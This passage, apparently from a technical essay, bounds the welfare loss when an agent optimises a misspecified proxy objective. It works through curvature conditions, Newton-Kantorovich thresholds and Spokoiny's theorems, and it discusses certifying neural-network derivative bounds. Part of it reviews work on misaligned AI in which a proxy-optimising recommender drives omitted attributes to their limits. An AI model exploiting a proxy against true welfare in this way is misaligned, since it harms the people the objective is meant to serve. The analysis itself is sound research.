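The curvature is 1, so Q = a²/2. At a = 1, Q is 0.5 although the loss is zero. For every larger a, the loss is a²/2 − ½, so Q remains too high by exactly one half. This overestimate can still mislead, because once the agent leaves the boundary its loss grows roughly in proportion to the overshoot. A designer who had tested proxies up to a = 1 would have seen no loss, but the loss is 0.01005 at a = 1.01 and 0.0202 at a = 1.02.

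Measuring a also becomes harder, because the relation ∇U(x̂) = −a holds only at an interior optimum. At a = 0.2 the agent chooses zero, where true welfare has slope −1. An evaluator who infers the gradient error from that slope gets 1 instead of 0.2, and predicts a loss of 0.5 when the actual loss is zero.

Constraints like this are common in public policy. Higbee (2026), in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, designs experiments that help a government choose a policy, such as a school-attendance subsidy, under a budget limit or a rule that the subsidy can't be negative. Higbee approximates regret (the welfare loss) by a quadratic function. The approximation keeps a first-order term D (minus the slope of welfare at the optimal policy) because constraints generally make D nonzero. In the example above, D = 1 and the exact loss is Dx + x²/2.

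A constraint can bind without producing a first-order loss. If the agent spends its whole budget under every proxy in question, only movements along the budget line matter, and x* can be an interior point of that line. The first-order term appears when an error makes the agent leave the constraint.

### A rival peak

Suppose that outside some region around x*, U is lower than U(x*) by at least Δ. If the value error δ = sup|e| is below Δ/2, the proxy's optimum must lie in the region. To prove this, compare any outside point x with x*:

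V(x) ≤ U(x*) − Δ + δ, and V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − δ.

So V(x*) exceeds V(x) by at least Δ − 2δ > 0, and x can't be the proxy's maximiser. If the region is closed and bounded and V is continuous, V has a maximum there, so the same argument proves that x̂ exists.

For an example where the condition fails, let U(x) be the larger of −x²/2 and −0.1 − (x − 10)²/2, for x between −12 and 12. U has two hills of the same shape, one with its top at 0 and the other with its top at 10, which is lower by 0.1. A linear error ax raises the top of the second hill by 10a relative to the first. As a rises past 0.01, the agent's choice jumps from about x = 0.01 to about x = 10.01, and its loss jumps from about 0.00005 to about 0.10005, roughly 2,000 times as much.

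Outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, U is at least 0.1 below its maximum, so Δ = 0.1. The error is largest at the ends of the range, where it reaches 12a, so the half-gap rule guarantees that the agent stays near zero for a below 0.0042. The proof requires only that e(x) − e(x*) < Δ at every outside point, which extends the guarantee to a below 0.0083, a little below the value at which the agent actually jumps.

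No general rule can replace the half with a larger fraction. If the error lowers the first hill by 0.051, raises the second by 0.051, and changes smoothly in the valley between them, the agent chooses x = 10 and loses 0.1. The error is level at the top of both hills, so a = 0 and Q = 0. An evaluator who made small changes around x̂ and measured true welfare would find a local optimum, so some information about distant outcomes is necessary.

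Rival peaks matter less for an agent that only climbs uphill from its starting point. In the two-hill example, an agent that starts at x* stays on the first hill until a reaches 5.01. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. In the notation used here, if U falls by at least c‖x − x*‖² within a distance ρ of x*, then a linear error with slope below cρ leaves a local optimum within ‖a‖/c of x*. The result assumes finitely many dimensions, where a continuous function on a closed ball always has a maximum. In the example, c = ½ and ρ = 5.01, so the result covers slopes up to 2.5. At a = 0.02, the climbing agent loses 0.0002 and the agent that finds the global maximum loses 0.1002, so the better optimiser loses about 500 times as much.

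### A flat direction

In the earlier example −x⁴/4, the loss grew as a^(4/3), which exceeds any fixed multiple of a² once a is small enough. For U(x) = −x⁴, the loss is (a/4)^(4/3), so a = 0.004 gives a loss of 0.0001, whereas a² is 0.000016.

In several dimensions, one flat direction is easy to overlook. Let U(x, y) = −x²/2 − y⁴, and suppose the error has slope 0.004 in both directions. The x-direction contributes 0.000008 to the loss, and the flat y-direction contributes 0.0001, or 93 per cent of the total. We can rule out flat directions by checking that the smallest eigenvalue of H, the least curvature in any direction, is positive.

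Moving along an exactly flat direction doesn't change welfare, so the risk comes from nearly flat directions. Suppose the agent can move at most a distance R in a direction with constant curvature k. The loss is a²/(2k) if the agent stops before the limit and kR²/2 if it reaches it. This loss is largest when k = a/R, where it equals aR/2. Without a known positive lower bound on the curvature, we therefore have to allow for a loss proportional to the error. If U is concave but otherwise unknown, and no two outcomes are more than R apart, the loss is at most ‖a‖R, because U can't rise faster on the way from x̂ to x* than it does at x̂.

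### The upper bound from strong concavity

Suppose that U has curvature at least m in every direction throughout a convex region containing both optima, and that both optima are interior. Let d be the distance between x* and x̂.

Go in a straight line from x* to x̂. The downward slope of U along the line starts at zero and steepens by at least m per unit of distance, so at x̂ it is at least md. It can't be more than ‖a‖, the length of the whole gradient there. Hence

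d ≤ ‖a‖/m.

For the loss, go back the other way. Welfare rises at a rate of at most ‖a‖ to begin with, and the rate drops by at least m per unit of distance, so

U(x*) − U(x̂) ≤ ‖a‖d − md²/2 ≤ ‖a‖²/(2m).

The second inequality holds because the middle expression is largest at d = ‖a‖/m. The derivation does not require a to be small. For the monopolist, whose error is large, the bound equals the exact loss of 8.

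Both bounds still hold when the optimum is on the boundary, provided that the feasible set is convex. In the first example above, the loss a²/2 − ½ is below the bound of a²/2. *Quadratic convergence of an SQP method for some optimization problems* (2025) proves the displacement bound for constrained quadratic problems, as a step in analysing an algorithm for control theory. It shows that when the curvature is at least λ, a change in the linear term moves the solution by at most the size of the change divided by λ. The lower bound on the loss fails at a boundary, so Q is no longer guaranteed to be accurate there.

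We can often justify a value of m only near x*, say within a distance ρ. If U is concave farther out, it is at least mρ²/2 below U(x*) everywhere beyond ρ, so the half-gap rule requires a value error below mρ²/4. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an error below 0.0625 keeps the agent within 0.5 of x*, and the loss is at most ‖a‖²/2. A linear error doesn't need a limit on its values, because V is then concave too and a slope below mρ is enough to keep the agent within ρ.

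### Why the upper bound doesn't make Q accurate

If the curvature of U is also at most S in every direction everywhere, the loss has a lower bound as well. From x̂, take a step of length ‖a‖/S straight uphill on U. The slope starts at ‖a‖ and drops by at most S per unit of distance, so the step gains at least ‖a‖²/(2S). The true optimum is no worse than the point it reaches, and therefore

‖a‖²/(2S) ≤ loss ≤ ‖a‖²/(2m).

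The quadratic estimate lies between the same two limits. That means the loss could be anything from m/S times Q to S/m times Q, and two functions with m = 1 and S = 1,000 come close to both extremes. For a linear error with a = 1, the limits on the loss are 0.0005 and 0.5:

| Curvature of U | Optimum x̂ | Exact loss | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 within 0.0001 of the peak, 1 beyond | 0.9001 | 0.495 | 0.0005 |
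| 1 within 0.001 of the peak, 1,000 beyond | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

Q is too low by a factor of 990 in the first row and too high by a factor of 999 in the second. Smoothing the jumps in curvature would hardly change these numbers.

The upper bound of 0.5 is valid in both cases. If the designer could buy a better proxy with a = 0.1, the upper bound would fall to 0.005. Buying it would reduce the loss by 0.495 in the first case and by about 0.0005 in the second, but the designer can't tell from the bounds which case applies. The loss also need not scale with the square of the error, even though its upper bound does. In the first case, the loss at a = 0.1 is 0.000005, so a tenfold increase in the error raises the loss about 99,000 times.

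A large S/m can also come from the choice of units alone. For U(x, y) = −(1,000x² + y²)/2, the ratio is 1,000 even though the curvature is the same everywhere and Q is exact. Multiplying the x-coordinate by the square root of 1,000 reduces the ratio to 1. It makes sense to choose coordinates in which the curvature at the peak is 1 in every direction before calculating S/m, because any ratio above 1 then comes from curvature that changes from place to place.

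### A bound that uses no derivatives

Kinks and jumps in slope are common in real objectives, for instance where a tax band begins. A weaker condition than strong concavity still gives a quadratic bound. Suppose that

U(x) ≤ U(x*) − c‖x − x*‖² for every feasible x,

and that the error has Lipschitz constant κ, meaning that e changes by at most κ per unit of distance. As in the proof of the 2δ bound, the welfare loss is at most e(x̂) − e(x*). This gives

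cd² ≤ loss ≤ κd.

The two ends imply d ≤ κ/c, and substituting this into κd gives loss ≤ κ²/c. Neither U nor e has to be differentiable, U doesn't have to be concave, and x* can be on the boundary.

Optimisation theorists call the condition second-order or quadratic growth. *Perturbation Analysis of Optimization Problems* (Bonnans and Shapiro, 2000) is a standard reference. *A Study of Condition Numbers for First-Order Optimization* (2020) compares several conditions that keep a function from being too flat around its optimum, and describes quadratic growth as the weakest of them.

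The constant in the bound κ²/c can't be improved. An example that attains it is U(x) = −κ|x| for |x| ≤ κ/c and −cx² beyond, which has a sharp peak at 0 and satisfies the growth condition. Adding the error κx makes the proxy flat from 0 to κ/c, so the agent may pick any point in that interval, and picking x = κ/c gives a loss of κ²/c. If the slope of the error were smaller than κ, there would be no loss.

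If U is strongly concave, then c = m/2 and the growth bound becomes 2κ²/m, which is four times the derivative-based bound even when κ = ‖a‖. Usually κ is larger than ‖a‖, because it bounds the slope of the error everywhere, not only at x̂. For the monopolist, with output between 0 and 8, κ = 8 and c = ½, so the growth bound is 128, while the actual loss is 8.

The condition also adapts to flat peaks. If U falls by at least c times the fourth power of distance from the peak, the same steps give d ≤ (κ/c)^(1/3) and a loss of at most κ(κ/c)^(1/3). For U(x) = −x⁴ and a slope of κ = 0.004, the bound is 0.00063 and the true loss is 0.0001. Both scale as κ^(4/3).

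A designer may prefer to check growth on the proxy, which can be inspected, and not on true welfare. *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization* (2024) takes its growth condition from Bonnans and Shapiro's book but assumes it for the perturbed function, and still bounds the distance between the optima by the error's Lipschitz constant divided by the growth constant. For the welfare loss this arrangement is even better. If V falls by at least c‖x − x̂‖² away from x̂, then V(x̂) exceeds V(x*) by at least cd², and

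loss = [e(x̂) − e(x*)] − [V(x̂) − V(x*)] ≤ κd − cd² ≤ κ²/(4c).

This assumes nothing about the shape of U beyond what the limit κ implies. The monopolist's profit falls by exactly the square of the distance from its peak, so c = 1 and the bound is 16, twice the true loss and an eighth of the previous figure. But κ still concerns true welfare, so we can't establish it from V alone.

Other fields also use the growth argument. *Extreme Point Pursuit* (2024) uses it to set the strength of a penalty. If an objective changes by at most K per unit of distance and the penalty for leaving a permitted set is λ times the squared distance from it, the optimum lies within K/λ of the set, and moving it to the nearest permitted point gives a result within K²/λ of the best. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) takes a displacement bound of this type from a survey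 by Bonnans and Shapiro, *Optimization Problems with Perturbations*, to limit how far a classifier's parameters move when its training objective changes. It then bounds the change in the objective's value by Lipschitz continuity alone, which gives the same rate as for the displacement, whereas the κ²/c argument would give the square of that rate.

### Is strong concavity credible for real welfare?

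Diminishing returns, which economists usually use to justify concave welfare, don't supply a useful m. For example, ln x has curvature 1/x², which falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.0001 at x = 100 and has no positive lower bound unless x has an upper limit.

A function that is strongly concave over an unbounded set also has to fall without limit, at least as fast as md²/2. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth objects to a different condition, discussed below, because it too excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Neth finds this implausible, since a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and adds that unbounded utilities cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty. The objection seems right to that extent, and it applies equally to assuming strong concavity over all conceivable outcomes.

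It doesn't count against strong concavity in a bounded region. Higbee assumes only that welfare is strongly concave in a neighbourhood of the optimal policy. This is enough for Higbee because the results are asymptotic and describe what happens as both waves of the experiment grow large. A designer with one fixed proxy has no growing sample to bring x̂ into the neighbourhood. The local assumption is believable enough for that designer, but the half-gap rule is hard to justify because it needs a limit on the value error at outcomes far from any that have been tried.

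### Proxies that leave something out

Errors of omission are the hardest case for these bounds. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model welfare as an increasing function of several attributes of the world, each with a lower limit, under a resource constraint. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes. Their first theorem shows that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards. So x̂ lies on the boundary even when x* is well inside it.

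Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any such proxy causes an arbitrarily large loss of utility, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough lower limit. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is roughly that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. It excludes utility functions with a lower limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns per unit of resources are enough to satisfy it if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero.

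So diminishing returns, the usual argument for concavity, help to produce an unlimited loss here. This is compatible with the upper bound ‖a‖²/(2m) because the bound grows too. When an attribute is left out, the size of the gradient error, ‖a‖, equals the size of that attribute's marginal value at x̂. The agent has driven the attribute to its lower limit, where diminishing returns make its marginal value highest. Reducing that limit further increases ‖a‖ and therefore the bound.

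Neth gives an example with two attributes. True utility is x + y, say happiness plus beauty, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither attribute below zero. The best state has x = y = 3.32 and utility 6.64. An agent maximizing a proxy that counts only x chooses x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a welfare loss (Neth's "ideal proxy loss") of 2.40. If the proxy instead gave y nine-tenths of its proper weight, the loss would be only 0.004.

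The omission can do harm or good compared with leaving things alone, depending on the starting point. From x = y = 3 the agent lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25, but from x = y = 2 it raises it from 4 to 4.25. Neth concludes that Compactness is too weak as well as too strong, because this example satisfies it and yet the agent can improve the world. The improvement is possible only because beauty, y, can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would give up those 10 units to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the welfare loss would be 12.3.

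Neth proposes two replacements for Compactness. Minimal Balance requires every truly optimal state to keep at least one omitted attribute above its lower limit, which guarantees a positive welfare loss. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its lower limit and that every state with that attribute at its limit is worse than the present one, which guarantees harm relative to the status quo. Both apply to utilities with a lower limit, and both seem more plausible than Compactness. They show that a loss occurs but put no upper bound on its size.

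In Neth's example, the strong-concavity bound on the loss is valid but too loose to be useful. Both optima lie on the edge of the feasible set, where x determines y, so x alone can serve as the outcome. The curvature of true utility along this edge rises from 1.39 at the optimum to 263 at the corner the agent chooses. The error is −y, and its slope at the corner is 19. With m = 1.39, the upper bound is 19²/(2 × 1.39) = 130, about twenty times the highest attainable utility. The value-error argument gives a much tighter bound, e(x̂) − e(x*), which equals the 3.32 units of beauty that the agent gives up. When a proxy omits an attribute, the total contribution of that attribute can give a tighter guarantee than its slope.

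Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that must keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy is U with those attributes fixed at their present values, the objective error is zero at every state the agent can reach, so the agent finds the best of them. Neth doubts that this is practical, since designers tend to omit an attribute because they can't measure it, which also makes it hard to hold constant.

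The quadratic estimate can stay close even when a proxy omits attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose welfare is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. In their plots, a proxy that rewards any two of the four eventually takes welfare below its starting level. Welfare is linear here, so m = 0 and strong concavity gives no bound, but the constraint's curvature takes the place of U's. If no attribute can be negative, the best state has all four at 5 and welfare of 20. A proxy with different non-negative weights then loses exactly 20(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between its list of weights and the true one. For small angles, this is close to 10θ², with θ in radians. An angle of 10 degrees reduces welfare by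 0.30. Leaving out two attributes is a 45-degree error and reduces welfare by 5.86. The quadratic formula gives 6.17, which is still close because the constraint curves equally at every point.

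## The guaranteed radius from a bound on the third derivative

In the two examples where Q was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, the curvature of U changed a thousandfold within 0.001 of the peak. A bound M on the third derivative rules out such jumps. M is a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, so the curvature of U in any direction changes by at most Mr between two points a distance r apart. If the curvature at x* is at least m in every direction, then at distance r from x* it is at least m − Mr, which is positive for r < m/M.

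M also limits what the second-order Taylor expansion leaves out. For any displacement d from x*,

|U(x*) − U(x* + d) − ½ dᵀHd| ≤ M‖d‖³/6.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, prove this by following the function along the straight line from x* to x* + d as t runs from 0 to 1. The second derivative in t differs from its starting value by at most M‖d‖³t. Integrating this bound twice gives M‖d‖³/6 at t = 1.

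Q depends on the slope a and not on d, so before we can use the inequality to judge how accurate Q is, we need to know how far an error with slope a can move the optimum.

### How far a linear error can move the optimum

Start at x* and walk away in a straight line. The downward slope of U is zero at first and steepens by at least m − Mr per unit of distance, so at distance r it is at least

mr − Mr²/2.

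A linear error can raise the proxy by at most ‖a‖ per unit of distance. If mr − Mr²/2 exceeds ‖a‖ at some r, the proxy decreases outward at every point on the sphere of radius r, so it must have a local maximum inside.

The expression mr − Mr²/2 is largest at r = m/M, where it equals m²/(2M). The argument therefore works for every error with ‖a‖ below m²/(2M). In terms of the normalised error h = ‖a‖M/m², the condition is h < ½. The local maximum then lies within

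(m/M)(1 − √(1 − 2h))

of x*. It is the only one within m/M, because the proxy is strictly concave that far out. At h = ½ exactly, a stationary point still exists, and it is a maximum if U is concave.

For small h this distance is close to ‖a‖/m, the bound that strong concavity gives. At h = 3/8 the distance is a third larger than that bound, and at h = ½ it is twice as large.

If U isn't concave everywhere, the half-gap rule also has to exclude a rival peak farther away.

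A one-dimensional example shows that the threshold can't be larger. The downward slope of U is mx − Mx²/2 up to x = m/M and stays at m²/(2M) beyond. This U is concave for positive x, and its curvature never changes faster than M. If the proxy adds a linear error with slope greater than m²/(2M), that slope exceeds the downward slope of U everywhere, so the proxy rises forever and x̂ doesn't exist.

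### The Newton-Kantorovich condition

The same threshold appears in the analysis of Newton's method, which solves an equation P(x) = 0 by repeatedly replacing P with its linear approximation. In 1948 L. V. Kantorovich published conditions that guarantee the method converges to a solution near its starting point. *Iterative process of order 2 without inverting the derivative* (2021) states them as B₀η₀K ≤ ½, where B₀ bounds the inverse of the derivative at the starting point, η₀ bounds the length of the first step, and K bounds the second derivative of P.

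The proxy's optimum solves ∇U(x) + a = 0. At x*, the left side equals a and its derivative is −H, so starting Newton's method there gives B₀ = 1/m, η₀ = ‖a‖/m and K = M. Their product is ‖a‖M/m², which is h. The first Newton step is H⁻¹a, the same displacement we used to derive Q. So if h ≤ ½, Newton's method would converge from the true optimum to the proxy's, and we can use this guarantee without running the method.

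The theorem also gives a second radius. *A condition number analysis of an algorithm for solving a system* (2007) quotes a version that works in any norm, and in the notation used here it excludes any other solution closer to x* than

(m/M)(1 + √(1 − 2h)),

as long as M is valid that far out. In one dimension, with a downward slope of mx − Mx²/2, the two radii are the two roots of mx − Mx²/2 = a. The nearer root is the proxy's peak. At the farther one the proxy stops falling and begins to rise again. As h approaches ½ the roots move together, and beyond ½ there are none.

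### How wrong Q can be inside the radius

The same one-dimensional objective gives the largest possible ratio of loss to Q. Write f = −U, so that f′(x) = mx − Mx²/2, and let s = x̂M/m be the displacement as a fraction of m/M. The condition f′(x̂) = a becomes h = s − s²/2. The loss is mx̂²/2 − Mx̂³/6, and Q is a²/(2m). Dividing one by the other gives

loss/Q = (1 − s/3)/(1 − s/2)², with s = 1 − √(1 − 2h).

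The ratio is smallest in the opposite case, where the curvature grows as fast as M allows and f′(x) = mx + Mx²/2. Then h = s + s²/2, and the ratio is (1 + s/3)/(1 + s/2)².

| Normalised error h | Largest move, as a multiple of ‖a‖/m | Highest loss/Q | Lowest loss/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.007 | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.035 | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.075 | 0.940 |
| 0.128 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.925 |
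| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| 3/8 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| ½ | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.78 |

The loss is within 10 per cent of Q for h up to about 0.128, and at h = ½ it is at most 8/3 times Q. Just above ½ there may be no optimum, so the highest ratio in the table jumps from 2.67 to infinity.

These numbers also give guaranteed radii for the ln cosh objectives, which all have the same curvature at the peak. Their third derivative never exceeds 0.77k, and m = 1, so h = 0.77ka. Someone who knows k can guarantee 10 per cent accuracy up to a = 0.17/k and that an optimum exists up to a = 0.65/k. The true limits are 0.42/k and 1/k.

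### The same ratio in any dimension

The highest ratios in the table still hold in several dimensions if we use the coordinates y = H^½(x − x*), in which the curvature at the peak is 1 in every direction. The size of the error is then α = (aᵀH⁻¹a)^½, the curvature-weighted measure. Let M_H be the bound on the third derivative in these coordinates, and let h_H = αM_H.

Now add the error gradually, as in the path formula for the loss, and let r be the distance that the optimum has moved at stage t. The curvature there is at least 1 − M_H r, so the optimum moves at a speed of at most α/(1 − M_H r). Integrating this from the start gives

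M_H r − (M_H r)²/2 ≤ t h_H,

which means that the curvature at stage t is at least √(1 − 2t h_H). Putting that into the path formula,

loss ≤ α² ∫₀¹ t/√(1 − 2t h_H) dt.

The right side is exactly Q times the highest ratio in the table, with h_H in place of h.

The same argument gives slightly weaker lower bounds on the loss than in one dimension, because the optimum may move fast in one direction while the curvature grows in another. The curvature at stage t is at most 2 − √(1 − 2t h_H), and the loss is at least 0.918Q at h_H = 0.128 and 0.77Q at h_H = 3/8. The 10 per cent guarantee therefore holds in any number of dimensions up to h_H = 0.127.

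The plain h is never smaller than h_H, so it is always safe to use, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose that near the peak

U(x, y) = −5x² + x³/6 − 0.05y²,

with curvature 10 in the x-direction and 0.1 in the y-direction. The third derivative is 1, and it involves only x. For an error with slope 1 along x, the plain formula takes m = 0.1 from the flat direction and gives h = 100, which guarantees nothing. The weighted value is 1/10² = 0.01, so the loss exceeds Q by at most 0.7 per cent.

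Many small errors can also add up to a large h. If the error has slope 0.01 in each of 10,000 directions, then ‖a‖ = 1, and h = 1 when m = M = 1. But if U is a sum of 10,000 one-dimensional functions, we can apply the table to each separately. Each has h = 0.01, so the total loss is again within 0.7 per cent of Q. Spokoiny (2026), in *Convergence of alternating minimization and sup-norm accuracy bounds in perturbed optimization*, extends this kind of coordinate-by-coordinate bound to functions whose coordinates interact weakly. The extension requires that, after rescaling each coordinate so that its own curvature is 1, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of H sum to less than 1.

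### Spokoiny's theorem and its constants

The most precise published version of the radius is Theorem 3.5 in the current text of *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*. Spokoiny allows a general way of measuring distance, and the theorem is simplest in the curvature-weighted units above. Suppose that −U is strongly convex, that M_H is valid within (4/3)α of x*, and that h_H ≤ 3/8. Then, for a linear error:

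- the optimum moves by at most (4/3)α;
- its displacement differs from H⁻¹a by at most (8/9)M_H α²;
- twice the proxy's gain, V(x̂) − V(x*), differs from α² by at most ½M_H α³.

Because Q = α²/2, the last line means that the relative difference between the gain and Q is at most h_H/2, or 19 per cent at the threshold.

The proof writes the displacement d as H⁻¹a plus a correction that depends on d through the changing curvature of U. It solves for d by repeatedly computing this sum from a guess and using the result as the next guess. M_H limits how strongly the correction responds to d, and when h_H ≤ 3/8, each round at least halves the distance between any two guesses. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution. The same argument works for any h_H below ½, but the constants grow, with 4/3 rising towards 2 as h_H approaches ½.

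Spokoiny's bound on the displacement is tighter than the general one for Newton's method. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) quotes a theorem that Yamamoto proved in 1986. It says that the distance from the point the first step reaches to the solution is at most 2h times the bound on that step's length. At h = 3/8 that is 75 per cent of the step, whereas Spokoiny's second bound is a third.

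The constants can't be improved. Remark 3.1 shows this with the function x²/2 − Mx³/6, the objective behind the "highest" column of the table. As h rises to 3/8, the ratio of the optimum's displacement to the slope approaches 4/3, the coefficient of the displacement error approaches 8/9, and the coefficient in the third bound approaches 40/81, which the theorem rounds up to ½. (Anyone checking this should subtract the linear term when minimising. The remark adds it, which moves the minimum to the side where the curvature grows, but the later Remark 3.2 has the sign right.)

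Spokoiny's May 2026 companion paper on alternating minimization still uses an older threshold of 4/9, with 3/2 for the displacement and ¾ where the revised theorem has 8/9. The same cubic function shows that ¾ is too small, so it matters which version of the constants one cites. At h = 0.4, which is inside the older threshold, the function's displacement differs from H⁻¹a by 0.95Mα².

### Errors with curvature of their own

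Theorem 3.5 covers linear errors only. A curved error changes the curvature of the proxy, and Theorem 4.5 accounts for this with a number Δ, which bounds the error's curvature at x* as a fraction of U's curvature in the same direction. Here the slope has to be the slope of e at x*, and M_H has to bound the third derivative of the proxy. The theorem requires Δ < 1 and lowers the threshold on h_H from 3/8 to (3/8)(1 − Δ)². The relative error in the estimated gain is then at most

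h_H/(2(1 − Δ)³) + Δ/(1 − Δ)².

For Δ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.24, and the second term alone is 0.31. This bound is only slightly loose, since a quadratic U and a quadratic error that makes the proxy 20 per cent flatter already give a gain 25 per cent above the estimate. The second term also doesn't shrink with the slope of the error, so if a designer halves the slope but leaves the curvature alone, the gain is smaller but the guarantee on the formula's accuracy is still no better than 31 per cent.

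The monopolist's error is too curved for this theorem. Total surplus has curvature 1 and the error adds another 1, so Δ = 1.

### From the proxy's gain to the welfare loss

All these bounds concern the proxy's gain. To bound the welfare loss, we swap the roles of U and V, as before, and apply Theorem 4.4, which handles a general smooth change of objective.

The theorem then uses only properties of U around x̂. Let Ĥ be the curvature matrix of U at x̂, and let

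Q̂ = ½ aᵀĤ⁻¹a

be the quadratic estimate with that curvature. Define α̂ and M̂ like α and M_H, but with Ĥ in place of H, and let ĥ = α̂M̂. If −U is strongly convex, M̂ is valid within (4/3)α̂ of x̂, and ĥ ≤ 3/8, then

|loss − Q̂| ≤ (ĥ/2) Q̂.

So the relative error of the estimate is at most half the normalised error. This bound is tighter when the estimate is too high, because the lower bound from Theorem 3.5 still applies and the loss is at least (1 − ĥ/3)Q̂.

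The bound no longer depends on the shape of the error, so it doesn't include Δ. The proof doesn't assume that x̂ maximises the proxy, so the bound also covers an agent that stops early, provided that a is minus the slope of U where it stops.

The function U(x) = x − exp(x) is an example in which the curvature varies. With a = 0.2, the agent chooses x̂ = 0.182, where the curvature is 1.2, and Q̂ = 0.0167. M must bound the size of the third derivative within (4/3) × 0.2/1.2 = 0.222 of x̂. The third derivative is largest in size at the upper end of this interval, x = 0.405, so M = 1.50. Then ĥ = 0.2 × 1.50/1.2² = 0.208, and the theorem guarantees that the loss is at most 10.4 per cent above Q̂. The exact loss is 0.0177, which is 6.1 per cent above Q̂.

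Measuring the curvature at x̂ rather than at x* is more convenient and, in the worst case, more accurate. For small h, Q can be too low by about 2h/3 in relative terms, but Q̂ by only about ĥ/3. If we have bounds only at x*, we can still bound ĥ. The curvature along the path is at least √(1 − 2h_H) times its value at the peak, so ĥ ≤ h_H/(1 − 2h_H). Therefore ĥ is at most 3/8 when h_H is at most 3/14, or about 0.21.

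### Where m and M come from

For a formula simple enough to differentiate by hand, calculus gives both constants. The difficulty is that M usually depends on the region, and the region has to contain an optimum whose position we don't know yet. Take U(x) = ln x − x, which peaks at x = 1 with curvature 1. Its third derivative is 2/x³, so over the interval from 1 − ρ to 1 + ρ we have M = 2/(1 − ρ)³:

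| Half-width ρ | M | Largest slope that guarantees an optimum in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 3.91 | 0.122 |
| 0.25 | 4.74 | 0.105 |

A narrow interval leaves the optimum little room to move, and a wide one raises M, the bound on the third derivative. The best choice is close to 0.2. An optimum actually exists for every slope below 1. The guarantee is conservative for positive slopes because they move the agent to the right, where the third derivative is small, while the bound has to use its larger size at the left end of the interval.

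*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) avoids circular reasoning in the same way, for neural networks that solve differential equations. The method fixes a ball of radius R and verifies a Lipschitz constant L inside it. It then computes η, the size of the first Newton step from the network's answer, and finds the smaller root t of η + Lt²/2 = t. If t ≤ R, a true solution of the discretised equation lies within t of the network's answer. If t > R, the verified ball is too small and the method gives no guarantee. With η = ‖a‖/m and L = M/m, the equation for t is the same one that gave the displacement bound above.

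When a neural network represents the objective, a computer can bound its derivatives over a whole region layer by layer. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, use the fact that the Hessian of a two-layer network is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one for each hidden unit. Each coefficient in the sum depends on the second derivative of that unit's activation function. They bound the inputs each unit can receive, then use those bounds to find the range of the second derivative. Using the upper end of that range for units with positive output weights, and the lower end for those with negative ones, gives a matrix at least as large as the Hessian throughout the region. If the network represents U and the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is negative, the absolute value of that eigenvalue is a valid m. If the eigenvalue is positive, as is likely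 for a network not designed to be concave, this bound cannot establish whether U is concave.

*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) obtains similar enclosures for deeper networks by interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in a calculation with an interval certain to contain it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that the program has to round every lower end down and every upper end up, because computers round ordinary sums. It also explains that interval arithmetic does not track how quantities are related. For x between 0 and 1, for example, it evaluates x − x as the interval from −1 to 1 instead of zero. The enclosures are therefore always valid but usually too wide. Splitting the region into smaller boxes narrows them but takes more computation.

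Entesari and Fazlyab present what is, to their knowledge, the first tractable upper bound on M for a neural network. It requires smooth activation functions such as tanh, since the kinks in ReLU rule out any finite M. They compute the bound recursively, combining bounds on each layer's first three derivatives with bounds on all the layers before it. One term contains the cube of the earlier layers' sensitivity to their input, so if the bound on that sensitivity is too high by a factor of two, the term is too high by a factor of eight.

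They tested the bound on a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a network with 6 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Their program divides the input region into pieces until its bounds on the network's output are tight enough. Compared with a method that uses only first-order information, using M reduced the number of pieces from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds at a tolerance of 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.001, it used about three quarters fewer pieces, but the running time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds. This is good evidence that M is computable and useful for a very small network. A reward model built on a language model is far larger. Even for the simpler problem of bounding curvature, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, leave tighter bounds for deeper networks to future work.

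Sampling is much easier than any of this, but it gives no guarantee. The fastest change in curvature among sampled points can only underestimate M, and the lowest sampled curvature can only overestimate m. Suppose that

U(x) = −x²/2 + 0.0001(cos(20πx) − 1),

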